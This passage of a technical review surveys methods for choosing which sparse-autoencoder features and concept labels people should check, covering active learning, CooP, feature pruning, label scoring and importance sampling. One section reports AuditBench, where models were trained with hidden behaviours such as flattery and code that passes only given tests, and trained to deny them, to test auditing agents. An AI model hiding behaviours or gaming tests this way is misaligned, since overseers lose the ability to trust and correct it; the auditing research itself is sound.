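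They also tried ranking words by how unsure the classifier was about which field each word indicated. But a word such as "the" can appear in any field, so it always looks uncertain, and asking about it would not help. SAE features may have the same problem. A label can be in doubt because the labelling model made a mistake, which a person could correct, or because the feature has no describable pattern, in which case asking wastes the person's time. The second case may be common, given how many activation maps the bird annotators left unnamed.

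Druck and colleagues also ran a small test with three live annotators. All three got better results from labelling words than from labelling whole texts, and grouping related words on the screen helped two of them. Between rounds, they waited an average of four to six minutes for the model to retrain on the word labels. Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, removed that wait with DUALIST, a system that selects both words and documents for annotators to label and trains fast enough to respond in real time. Its accuracy was at least as good as that of earlier methods.

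Another option is to ask annotators for their reasons as well as a label. In *Active Learning++* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), the annotator decides whether a person earns more than $50,000 and ranks attributes such as occupation by how much they mattered to the decision. The system trains ten classifiers, asks about the person for whom their predictions differ most, and gives more weight to classifiers whose attribute rankings are closer to the annotator's. It needed an average of 11.8 questions to reach an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 25.9 without the rankings. However, the annotator in this experiment was a classifier trained on the whole training set, and real people would probably rank attributes less consistently.

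### Questions that are likely to get a yes

A system can also choose questions to which the person will probably say yes. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) defines a concept such as anxiety as a list of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. The concept counts as present if any code on the list appears in a patient's record. The user starts each list with one code, then accepts or rejects further codes that the system proposes. For example, a user might reject "other insomnia" as a sign of anxiety even if adding it would improve the model's predictions.

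The system first estimates how accurate the model would be with each remaining code on the list, and keeps the top 5%. It then proposes whichever of these the user is most likely to accept, based on the user's answers about similar codes.

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on hospital records of patients with depression and on restaurant reviews, with ten proposals per concept. On the hospital records, the concepts were right 78% of the time, compared with 60% when active learning used the same number of questions to label whole records. For the reviews, the figures were 71% and 61%. Predictions of the final outcome improved by only about 3 percentage points in each case. The user was a program that accepted every term on a list the researchers had written, so the test shows what the rule could achieve with error-free answers.

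Preferring likely acceptances makes sense here because a rejected code leaves the list unchanged. When a person checks machine labels, however, accepting a label leaves the dictionary unchanged, while rejecting it can lead to a better name. A rule for checking labels should therefore favour those that are probably wrong. Uncertainty sampling doesn't quite do this, because it gives top priority to labels that are 50% likely to be wrong and ranks them above labels that are 95% likely to be wrong.

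### Adding up uncertainty, influence and cost

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined several considerations in one rule, called CooP (Cooperative Prediction). Each question asks for the true value of one concept on one image. CooP gives every concept that nobody has answered yet a score:

score = a × uncertainty + b × influence − c × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for the concept. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the leading class once the concept's value is known. Cost is what it takes to get the answer. Chauhan and colleagues rescale the three quantities to a common range and choose the weights a, b and c by testing different values on separate data. The system asks about the concept with the highest score, puts the answer into the model, and recalculates the scores.

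In this invented example, all three weights are 1.

| Concept | Uncertainty | Influence | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

CooP picks B. Uncertainty alone would pick A, whose answer would barely change the prediction. Without the cost term, C would come first with a score of 1.3, even though one answer about C costs four and a half times as much as one about B. If the weight a is more than one and a half times the weight b, A overtakes B, so poorly chosen weights could lead to something close to uncertainty sampling.

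Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on bird photographs, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, using recorded labels instead of answers from live people. They report gains of 5% to 10% over competing methods with five queries. They also report a gain of 20% to 25% over asking about concepts in a fixed order, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the comparison. On the birds, ranking concepts by uncertainty alone or by influence alone did better than a fixed order, and combining the two did better than either. For the chest X-rays, the researchers consulted experts and scored each concept 1, 3 or 10 for how hard it was to label. Taking these scores into account improved accuracy for the same total labeling effort.

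The influence term, as Chauhan and colleagues define it, can underrate useful questions. It averages the class probability over the possible answers and then compares that average with the current probability, so a rise and a fall can cancel out. Suppose a species has a probability of 50%, which would become 90% after a yes and 10% after a no, and both answers are equally likely. The average is still 50%, so the influence is zero, even though either answer would make the classification much more certain.

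Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a measure that avoids this:

expected change = p × D(yes) + (1 − p) × D(no)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and D measures how far an answer would move the class probabilities. D is never negative, so changes in opposite directions add up.

### Recorded answers that a live person couldn't give

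Shin and colleagues compared six rules for selecting concepts to correct and found large differences between them. On the bird photographs, halving the classifier's error took 43 corrections when the concepts were chosen at random, but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. On a set of skin images, the expected-change rule was best, but its lead over random choice was smaller.

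The bird results probably overstate what live annotators could achieve, because of how the researchers prepared the labels. In both studies, they gave every bird the majority value for its species on each concept. If most photographs of crows in the data show black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, including those whose wings aren't visible.

This affects which questions look useful. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, CooP selects questions about the colour under a bird's tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which are closed. The model's predictions for these concepts are uncertain because the photograph doesn't show them clearly. A person seeing the same photograph may also be unable to judge them, but the recorded label comes from other birds of the same species, so it is partly a hint about the species.

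When Shin and colleagues replaced the majority labels with each photograph's own labels, corrections chosen at random or by uncertainty didn't reduce the error. Even a rule that used the true answers to fix the worst mistakes first helped less than before, and the error began to rise after about ten corrections. The classifier had also learned from these noisier labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of noisier corrections.

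In a separate test, the researchers examined the common practice of recording a concept as absent when the annotator is unsure. They used photographs on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Corrections made this way raised the error to more than seven times its original level. A rule that selects doubtful cases will often lead to questions that annotators can't answer, so they need a way to say that they can't tell.

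### Human time and computing time

A rule that simulates the effect of every answer uses more computation than random choice. Shin and colleagues write the total cost of the expected-change rule as roughly

total = g + (2k + 2) × f + n × h

where g is the time the model needs to predict the concepts, f is the time it needs to predict the class from them, k is the number of concepts, n is the number of human answers, and h is the time per answer. Random choice replaces (2k + 2) × f with a single f. If human answers are cheap compared with running the model, random choice can therefore come out ahead, because the saved computation pays for more answers.

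Human answers took far more time than computation. On the bird data, a person took about 0.7 seconds to answer for each concept, while running g took about 0.019 seconds and running f about 0.00003 seconds. Scoring all 112 concepts would take less than 0.01 seconds. The ranking of the rules stayed the same when Shin and colleagues included these times.

The balance could be different for SAE features. The part of a bird classifier that predicts a species from concepts is tiny, but directly measuring an SAE feature's influence means running a language model with the feature changed. If one run took 0.1 seconds, testing a million features on a single input would take about 28 hours. Estimating the effects from gradients, as in SHIFT, avoids most of this computation.

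The time a person needs also varies from question to question. Herde and colleagues list several active learning methods that estimate this time in advance, either from logs of earlier work or from simple properties such as the number of words in a document. Tsou and Lin's method groups items and divides each item's usefulness by the average time people took to label items in its group. Arora and colleagues' method estimates the time for each pairing of item and annotator, since people can take different amounts of time on the same document.

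A document's length does not always predict how long it takes to label. In Raghavan and colleagues' study, the correlation between the two was only 0.29. But ignoring time can also be a mistake, because Shin and colleagues noticed that the expected-change rule tended to start with concepts that took people longer. Something similar could happen with SAE features, since one that responds to several unrelated things is likely both to have a doubtful label and to take longer to check.

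The uncertainty rule saves much less work when concepts are counted in groups rather than individually. The 112 bird concepts form 28 groups, such as the possible colours of a wing, and a person who looks at the wing can fill in the whole group at once. When Shin and colleagues counted groups, halving the error took 7 groups with the uncertainty rule and 11 with random choice, compared with 12 and 43 individual concepts. Reviewers of SAE features could benefit from grouping too, for instance by looking at several features with similar directions together.

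### When a rule does no better than chance

A selection rule can beat random choice on one task and fail to do so on another. In Druck and colleagues' experiments, choosing the most frequent words beat random choice by 7.5 percentage points on the advertisements but lost to it by 9 points on the references. Chauhan and colleagues compared CooP with a method that learns by trial and error which concepts to ask about. That method ended slightly ahead of CooP on the knee X-rays but never improved on random choice for the chest X-rays, partly because it needs a lot of data.

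Shin and colleagues used artificial data to investigate the causes. One of their rules picks the concept expected to reduce doubt about the class the most. It was the best of the rules that didn't use the true answers when the classes came in groups of ten very similar ones, but it did worse than random choice when the classes weren't grouped. It also did worse than random choice on the bird photographs when the part of the model that predicts the species had learned from predicted concepts instead of true ones.

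The uncertainty rule became less effective when the researchers added a lot of noise to the inputs, probably because the model's predictions were so poor that its uncertainty no longer matched its errors. On the skin images, correcting concepts increased the average error under three of the four training methods, regardless of which concepts were corrected first.

A ranking rule is worth testing against random choice on a small scale before reviewers commit most of their time to it. A random sample of features would also show roughly how many machine labels are wrong across the dictionary, which a sample of doubtful labels can't do.

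### Letting people choose

Rules based on uncertainty miss mistakes about which the model is confident. They would miss the machine label about technology and troubleshooting, on a feature that responded mainly to informal French, if the labelling model was confident in it. A person browsing freely might notice the mistake.

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptExtract, a system in which people choose the examples used to train a concept detector. The user wants to find out how a particular concept, such as shadows on a road, affects an image model. The screen shows small patches cut from many images, with similar patches close together. The user picks some that contain the concept and some that don't, and can mark the relevant part of a patch. A small network then learns to detect the concept from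 the image model's activations. The user can sort patches by the detector's confidence and correct its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues recommend looking for patches that the detector gets confidently wrong.

They compared this with ordinary active learning on images of objects lying on roads, training the same detector in four stages in both versions. In the active learning version, the system chose the examples that most confused the detector, and nobody marked the relevant part. This version used 44 examples, with ten positive and ten negative in the first stage and four of each in every later stage. The researchers tried several numbers of examples in the user-led version, and the detector was always more precise than with active learning, even with only 16 examples.

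This is the most direct evidence here that people can choose better than an uncertainty rule, and it is more relevant to SAE features than the document studies because the detector worked on a model's activations. But the experiment covered only two concepts, toy cars and a class called "standard objects", and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many people did the labelling. People also both picked the examples and marked the relevant part, so the advantage could have come from either or both. Zhao and colleagues say the most important open question is which parts of the interface helped.

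The measure of success, how many of the detector's most confident predictions were right, may also have favoured the users. Looking for confident mistakes is a good way to raise that number, whereas an uncertainty rule selects borderline cases, which the measure largely leaves out.

The choice of activations also had a large effect. When the researchers took them from a different image model, precision among the top 50 patches rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for toy cars and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. Better choices by the user can't fully make up for activations that barely separate the concept from everything else.

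Browsing becomes harder as the collection grows. For the road images, Zhao and colleagues cut more than 4 million patches down to 2,533 before showing them to anyone, and they note that their interface wouldn't be effective with many more patches. A dictionary of millions of features would need a similar cut, so even a user-led search would depend on earlier automatic selection.

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is working on combining model-led and user-led labelling. It describes model-led labelling as efficient but limited to items the model already rates as uncertain, and user-led labelling as slow and hard to scale. Its project builds on a framework by Bernard and colleagues, who compared visual labelling with active learning in a 2017 experiment. In this framework, the annotator sees the data laid out on a screen, with visual cues marking the items the model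 would select for labelling, but can pick others. Ecologists already use a tool of this kind to label animal sounds in long field recordings.

### Adapting the rules to SAE features

None of these experiments asked people to name SAE features. CooP is probably the closest match, because each answer changes a single prediction without retraining anything, much as a new name changes a single entry in the dictionary. The document studies are a looser match because their answers retrained the classifier.

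Each term of CooP would need a substitute. An SAE feature's label doesn't come with a probability of being right, but a language model can test how well the label predicts where the feature fires, as in the labelling pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. If the label predicts badly, it may be wrong, or the feature may have no clear meaning. Generating several alternative labels can help tell these cases apart. If one predicts much better, a good description exists, and a person could check it. If all of them fail, a person might still see a pattern that the language model missed, but is more likely to waste time looking.

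The right measure of a feature's influence would depend on the team's goal. SHIFT's measure of a feature's effect suits a team repairing one classifier. A team maintaining a shared dictionary would care more about how often a feature turns up in different investigations. The ranking would also account for expected reviewing time, which a team could estimate from its first few hundred answers.

Since a person can add something only when a label is wrong and a better one exists, the terms could be multiplied instead of added:

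priority = chance that the label is wrong and fixable × influence ÷ expected time

In an invented example, one label has a 60% chance of being wrong and fixable, an influence of 1 and an expected time of 30 seconds, which gives a priority of 0.02. Another has only a 20% chance, but an influence of 10 and an expected time of 60 seconds, which gives 0.033, so it comes first. A very doubtful label with an influence of zero could still score well under CooP's sum, but its priority under the product would be zero.

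This formula is untested, and the studies of older rules give good reason to test it before relying on it. A fair trial would have annotators spend equal time on features chosen by the formula, features chosen at random, and features they chose themselves. It would then measure whether the new names helped other people with a real task, such as finding the features that make a classifier depend on gender.

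## Cutting millions of features to a short list

Ranking every feature in a large dictionary would take a lot of work, most of it on features irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, used a dictionary of 524,288 features for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. An average prompt activated at most about 4,200 of them, or less than 1%.

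Uncertainty-based ranking could still put many of the other 99% near the top. A filter is a quick, rough test that removes them before ranking. At an invented rate of two minutes per feature, a reviewer would need about 17,500 hours for the whole dictionary, 140 hours for the features active on one prompt, and a little over three hours for a list of 100.

### Keeping the features that affect one behaviour

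PIE starts from a task. In one of its two test tasks, the model has to complete a prompt which says that Arthur and Ruby had an argument and ends with "afterwards Ruby said to". The correct completion is "Arthur". The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and writes to several later ones. Attribution graphs can use the same kind of feature.

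The pipeline runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the right answer. It then scores each feature f at each token t:

score(f, t) = Σₛ (Δa × Wₛ) · gₛ

Δa is how much more strongly the feature fires on the original prompt than on the corrupted one. Wₛ is what the feature writes into later layer s per unit of activation. The gradient gₛ measures how a small change in that layer's activations would change the model's preference for the right name. The score therefore estimates how much this firing of the feature contributed to the right answer. Chen and colleagues call the method feature attribution patching.

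Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so Δa is 2. If each unit of activation raises the preference for "Arthur" by 0.2 through one later layer and lowers it by 0.05 through another, the score is 2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.3. One forward and backward pass gives the gradients for all the features. The pipeline keeps only the K firings with the largest scores in absolute value.

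Scoring features one by one can miss those that matter mainly in combination. PIE therefore takes a second look at features near the cut-off and tests each with eight partners from among the features it has already kept:

joint effect = effect of both − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

It takes the median over the eight partners, scales it by the partners' own typical effect, and replaces a negative result with zero so that overlap with a partner doesn't count against a feature. The final score is

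adjusted score = scaled attribution + 3 × scaled joint effect

One feature kept by this adjustment responds to words that start with "J". On its own it fell just below the cut-off, but it strengthened a later feature for given names, and their combined effect was 0.156 greater than the sum of their separate effects. Its combined effect with a feature specifically for "Jacob" was 0.375 less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because the two represent much of the same information.

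Only then does the pipeline label the surviving features, with GPT-5.2 writing the descriptions and GPT-5 mini testing them.

### What the pruning saved

Chen and colleagues tested the pruned models on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the KL divergence for the task with two names. It is 0 when the pruned model gives the same next-token probabilities as the original, and it grows as those probabilities diverge.

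| How the pipeline chose | Firings kept | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation | 50 | 1.59 | 1.29 |
| Attribution score | 50 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| Attribution score with joint adjustment | 50 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Attribution score | 75 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Replacing features one at a time | 50 | 1.26 | 0.81 |

With the joint adjustment, 50 firings matched the fidelity of 75 chosen by attribution alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that this cuts the work of interpretation by a third, since labelling work grows in proportion to the number of features. The saving could be smaller in practice, because both figures count firings on one prompt. A feature that fires on three tokens can count three times, but the pipeline needs to label it only once for the whole data set.

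The adjustment also helps only when the list is very short. At 100 firings it lowered the divergence on both models by just 0.01, and at 200 it made no difference. Replacing features one at a time did about as well at 50 firings, but took roughly 200 hours of computing for 2,000 prompts instead of 24. This method also soon stopped providing new information, because most single replacements had no measurable effect once other features compensated for them.

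A short list can match the larger list and still explain the behaviour poorly. With 50 firings, the pruned models recovered only about 30% of the original preference for the right name on Llama and 34% on Gemma. With 800 firings, they recovered 76% and 90%. One feature that the pipeline kept at 100 firings but lost at 50 responds to the "and" that links two names, so a person reading the shorter list would miss part of how the model handles the sentence.

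Pruning saves much more than a third of the cost of labelling everything. At an estimated 2.35 cents per feature, labelling and testing the full Llama dictionary would cost about $12,300. Across 2,000 prompts, pruning left about 4,400 distinct features, which would cost about $103. These estimates cover only machine labelling. Nobody read the short lists, so the study doesn't show how much human time they would save or whether they would help people understand the behaviour better.

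The features at the top of the list may be easier to interpret. Clarity measures how well a language model can write text that activates a feature, given only the feature's label. On the docstring task, which uses the descriptions programmers write inside functions, average clarity on Llama was 0.77 with 50 firings and 0.64 with 100. This fits the SHIFT study, where people found features with large effects much easier to interpret than random ones.

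### A filter for an auditing agent

PIE requires the user to specify which behaviour to explain. An auditor looking for hidden problems doesn't know this in advance, so has to filter features by other signs. Language models can do some of this filtering by flagging attribution graphs for human review or discarding features that look uninformative.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a test for such audits. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the given tests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could question the model and use one additional tool. It ended by making ten guesses, and succeeded if a machine judge found the hidden behaviour among them.

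For the SAE tool, the researchers ran each model on 50 general prompts, such as questions about its real purpose, and kept the 50 most active features at every token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed features about punctuation, single words, formatting and other low-level patterns. It scored each token from 0 to 1 on how well the remaining features formed a common theme, and the tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4. For example, a cluster about government, regulation and public policy would pass.

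Even after this filtering, SAE features helped little with any type of model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% using the best tool, which generated varied text for the model to continue.

SAEs helped most clearly on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without the features and in 8 of 16 with them, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15. The researchers had also used this model when they chose the coherence threshold, so the result may overstate how well the filter works.

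In another case, the filter kept relevant features but the agent still failed. For the model that wrote code to pass specific tests, the tool returned features about input and output formats in competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking how the model handled test cases. A person might have made the connection, but the study had no human auditors.

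The filter may also have removed useful evidence. Claude had instructions to exclude generic assistant behaviour and, when scoring coherence, to reject features about the assistant's communication style. Several of the hidden behaviours were stylistic, including flattery and an increasingly enthusiastic tone. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how many relevant features each step removed, so it isn't clear whether better filtering would have helped.

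### Starting from a person's question

A person who already has a question can use it to choose which features to inspect. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) describes a system in which a radiologist marks part of a mammogram and retrieves the neurons that respond to it. Radiologists could label a few neurons at a time during ordinary work, whereas an earlier approach required them to label a model's neurons before they could use it.

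For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the system highlights the parts of the image where activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. It then compares this map with the radiologist's mark:

overlap = area in both ÷ area in either

If the mark covers 100 pixels, the map covers 80 and they share 40, the overlap is 40 ÷ 140, or about 0.29. The system highlights every neuron whose overlap exceeds 0.2. The radiologist looks at other images that strongly activate these neurons and can give a whole group the same name.

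Looking at other images is important because overlap shows only where a neuron responded, so a neuron that responds to bright edges could match a mark around a tumour. Lu and Perer assume that neurons with similar meanings usually have similar maps. They hadn't yet evaluated the system extensively and didn't report how often the retrieved neurons were relevant.

In text, where there is no region to circle, people can search SAE features by concept. Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built a tool for searching about 1.7 million features from the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The user enters a concept or loads a list, such as a set of 1,448 everyday things. The tool converts each concept and each feature's machine label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then shows the features whose labels have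 a similarity to the concept above an adjustable threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

Searching for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News. That mistake is easier to spot than a missing result. The search compares the concept with a feature's label, not with what activates the feature, so a search for "French" would probably miss the feature for informal French whose label was about technology and troubleshooting. Concept search is therefore a poor way to find labels that need correcting, though it works well for finding features with accurate labels. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on label quality.

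### Features that predict a behaviour without causing it

Many filters look for features whose activity correlates with the behaviour. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tested this approach in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), using wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. A feature may predict mistakes because it responds to something about the test, such as the wording of the prompt, rather than to anything that causes the wrong answer.

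The researchers gave each feature an artifact-risk score based on whether its activity depended on four things: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, or the topic and text of the question. They converted each result to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting and used the highest of the four as the score. They applied the score to an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false answers. Of the 711 features its classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) scored above the 0.80 threshold in every setting where the method had selected them.

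The score measures relative risk, not the probability that an artifact explains the feature, so the HalluSAE result doesn't mean that 95.5% of the features were useless. High scores are also common because the score takes the worst of four percentiles. If the four checks were unrelated, 59% of all features would exceed 0.80 in any one setting, though the HalluSAE result is well above that.

HalluSAE's classifiers ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a correct one 77.5% of the time, but classifiers built from randomly chosen active features did so 76.1% of the time. Changing HalluSAE's features shifted the model's preference between answers far more than changing random features did, but it didn't correct mistakes at a detectably higher rate. The researchers' own filter removed features with high artifact risk. Changing the remaining features on the question or answer options corrected 0.19%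 of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features, which is a real difference but too small for dependable repairs.

Ranking features by the strength of a statistical link can also put the wrong one first. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the same problem appeared across four pairs of models and SAEs.

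Their explanation is that ordinary prompts show only how the output varies along with the activations that those prompts produce. Switching a feature off can create a combination of activations that no prompt produced. Two models could give identical outputs on every observed prompt and still react differently to that change, so no statistic computed from those prompts alone can settle what the change will do. Gradients add the missing information about how the model responds to small changes. When switching off a single feature had any effect, gradients correctly predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear prediction from the feature's activity. (The linear method read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that fired only earlier.)

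Choosing features by how strongly they activate has the same weakness. In PIE, keeping the most active features gave the worst results in the table. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that fires strongly on "primary" but makes the model repeat "school" when turned up. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

The right filter depends on what the reviewer will do with the features. Filtering by activity works reasonably well for collecting features to name, since a name usually describes what activates the feature, but it works poorly for choosing which features to switch off.

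### Checking what the filter rejected

Attribution scores can also be wrong. They estimate the effect of a large change by scaling up the effect of a tiny one, which is inaccurate when the model's response is nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests a way to flag doubtful estimates and correct only those. On three models, the method flagged 7% to 19% of components, and correcting their estimates reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

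Even a perfectly accurate score covers only the outcome someone chose to measure. Suppose the team with the contract summariser filters for features that make its summaries sound stiff. A feature that makes the model leave out cancellation fees may have no effect on tone, so it would score near zero and nobody would see it. Lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't help, because the feature could be anywhere among the rejects.

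Reviewing a random sample of the rejected features gives an unexpected feature some chance of reaching a person and helps estimate how often the filter makes mistakes. If 10% of the rejected features were rejected wrongly, a sample of 60 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. If a reviewer checks all 60 correctly and finds no mistakes, the true share of mistakes among the rejected features is probably below about 5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

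5% of a million rejected features is 50,000. A small sample can reveal a common fault, such as a rule that removes everything about the assistant's style, but it will almost certainly miss any one dangerous feature. The reviewer also has to look at more than the measure the filter used, or they will overlook the summariser's missing fees just as the filter did.

When the concern is missing a large effect on a known outcome, a computer can do more of the checking. *AtP* (2024) uses random groups of a model's components to put an upper limit on the effect of any component that attribution missed. It compares the average effect of groups that include a given component with the average for groups that don't. Testing more groups tightens the limit.

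A sample can also improve estimates for unmeasured components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, grouped neurons by attribution score and measured the exact effects of a few from each group. On any one prompt, many of the errors were in the same direction, so they added the median error to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. For Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than measuring only the highest-scoring neurons with the same computing time. They worked with neurons and attention heads, so the gain could differ for SAE features.

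Having people check even a few rejected features could correct many of the filter's mistakes. If a reviewer finds that the filter removed a feature about flattery because its label mentioned the assistant's tone, the team can change the rule responsible and run the filter again. This could bring back hundreds of features that the same rule had removed.

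## Which examples to show, how many people to ask, and how to use doubtful answers

Annotators judging a feature are usually shown its top-activating examples, because these are easy to find and tend to have something obvious in common. But they can make a poor label look right, as they did with "legal language" for feature 20,417.

### Recall and precision

A label can be too narrow and leave out inputs that activate the feature, or too broad and cover inputs that don't. Recall falls when a label is too narrow, and precision falls when it is too broad:

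recall = inputs that activate the feature and fit the label ÷ all inputs that activate the feature

precision = inputs that activate the feature and fit the label ÷ all inputs that fit the label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets. It fires on the test images of two dogs and a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A label's overlap with the neuron is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either.

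| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Cat | 1 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Pet | 3 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Animal | 6 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% |

If an annotator sees only a feature's top-activating images, and these show two dogs and a cat, "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a label fits such images measures only recall. The test also misses part of recall, because it leaves out weaker activations. Precision alone doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so "cat" gets a perfect score even though the feature also responds to dogs.

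### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 of the formulas that researchers have used to score labels, using neurons and similar units from image and language models. They started with the best label for each unit and a list of the inputs that fit that label. In the missing labels test, they deleted about half of the list at random, which made the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, which made the label too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both tests.

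The table shows how often some of the scores fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |

A score passed only if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also for simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, but correlation was also the best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. It averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, compared with 0.67 for recall.

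Accuracy is a poor score for feature labels because most features rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 passages, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label is right about 9,990 passages, so its accuracy is 99.9%, but its F1 score is only 0.67. The problem would be particularly bad for SAE features, because they are trained to fire rarely.

The last row of the table is a common shortcut in work on language models, including OpenAI's study of GPT-2. Half the test inputs are ones that strongly activate the feature, and half are random. In the example above, 25 random passages would have only a 2.5% chance of including any of the 10 passages that the label wrongly covers.

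EleutherAI, a research group, describes a version of Paulo and colleagues' label test that uses activating passages from every tenth of the activation range and 20 random passages on which the feature doesn't fire. This covers the weaker activations, but the random passages can still fail to show that a label is too broad. A better test of the label "legal language" would include court judgments and other passages chosen because they fit the label.

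Generating test images or passages from a label doesn't show whether the label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to pets but is labelled "cat", every generated picture of a cat would activate it, so the test would support the label even though the label leaves out dogs.

### Choosing inputs and correcting for the choice

Correlation compares a feature's activation with the label on every input:

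correlation = average of z(activation) × z(label fits)

Here z(v) is v minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. A computer can measure all the activations, but people have to judge which inputs fit the label. Asking three people about each of 50,000 images, at $0.004 per answer, would cost $600 per label.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a cheaper method for neurons in image classifiers in *Beyond Top Activations*. Crowdworkers see a label and 15 images side by side and select the images that fit the label. They don't see how strongly the neuron responded to any image, so they only need to understand the label and the images.

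Choosing the images at random would waste most of the answers. If a label fits one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none that fit. The researchers instead use importance sampling, which favours the images likely to affect the correlation most. For 80% of the draws, the chance of choosing an image is proportional to

|z(activation) × z(estimated fit)|

The estimated fit comes from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The other 20% of draws are random, so any image can be selected, including those that SigLIP scores wrongly.

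A sample chosen this way contains far too many images that fit the label, so each answer needs a weight:

weight = chance of selection under random sampling ÷ actual chance of selection

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 images look likely to fit a label and 900 look unlikely. The system draws 50 from each group. Each likely image is five times as likely to be drawn as it would be at random, so its answer has a weight of 0.2. Each answer about an unlikely image has a weight of 1.8. If 40 of the likely images and 1 of the unlikely ones fit, the raw share is 41%, but the corrected share is

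(40 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) ÷ 100 = 9.8%

The correlation uses the same weights in its means, standard deviations and final average. Because of these weights, a wrong answer about an image that was unlikely to be drawn counts nine times as much here as one about a likely image. Making 20% of the draws at random keeps every weight to at most 5, which limits the effect of any one wrong answer.

Importance sampling needed about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. The reduction depends on how well the model used to choose images recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* tested this with SigLIP in a simulation with 180 images per neuron and no human error. When SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, the estimated correlation was off by an average of 9% with importance sampling and 68% with random sampling. When SigLIP did little better than chance,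 the two methods had almost the same error, at 26.8% and 27.1%.

Sampling by activation alone also worked much better than random sampling, though not as well as using SigLIP. It could suit queries that ask people to name a feature, since there is no label yet for a model to compare with the inputs. For SAE features in a language model, a machine judge could replace SigLIP, but these experiments didn't test that.

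### Combining answers that disagree

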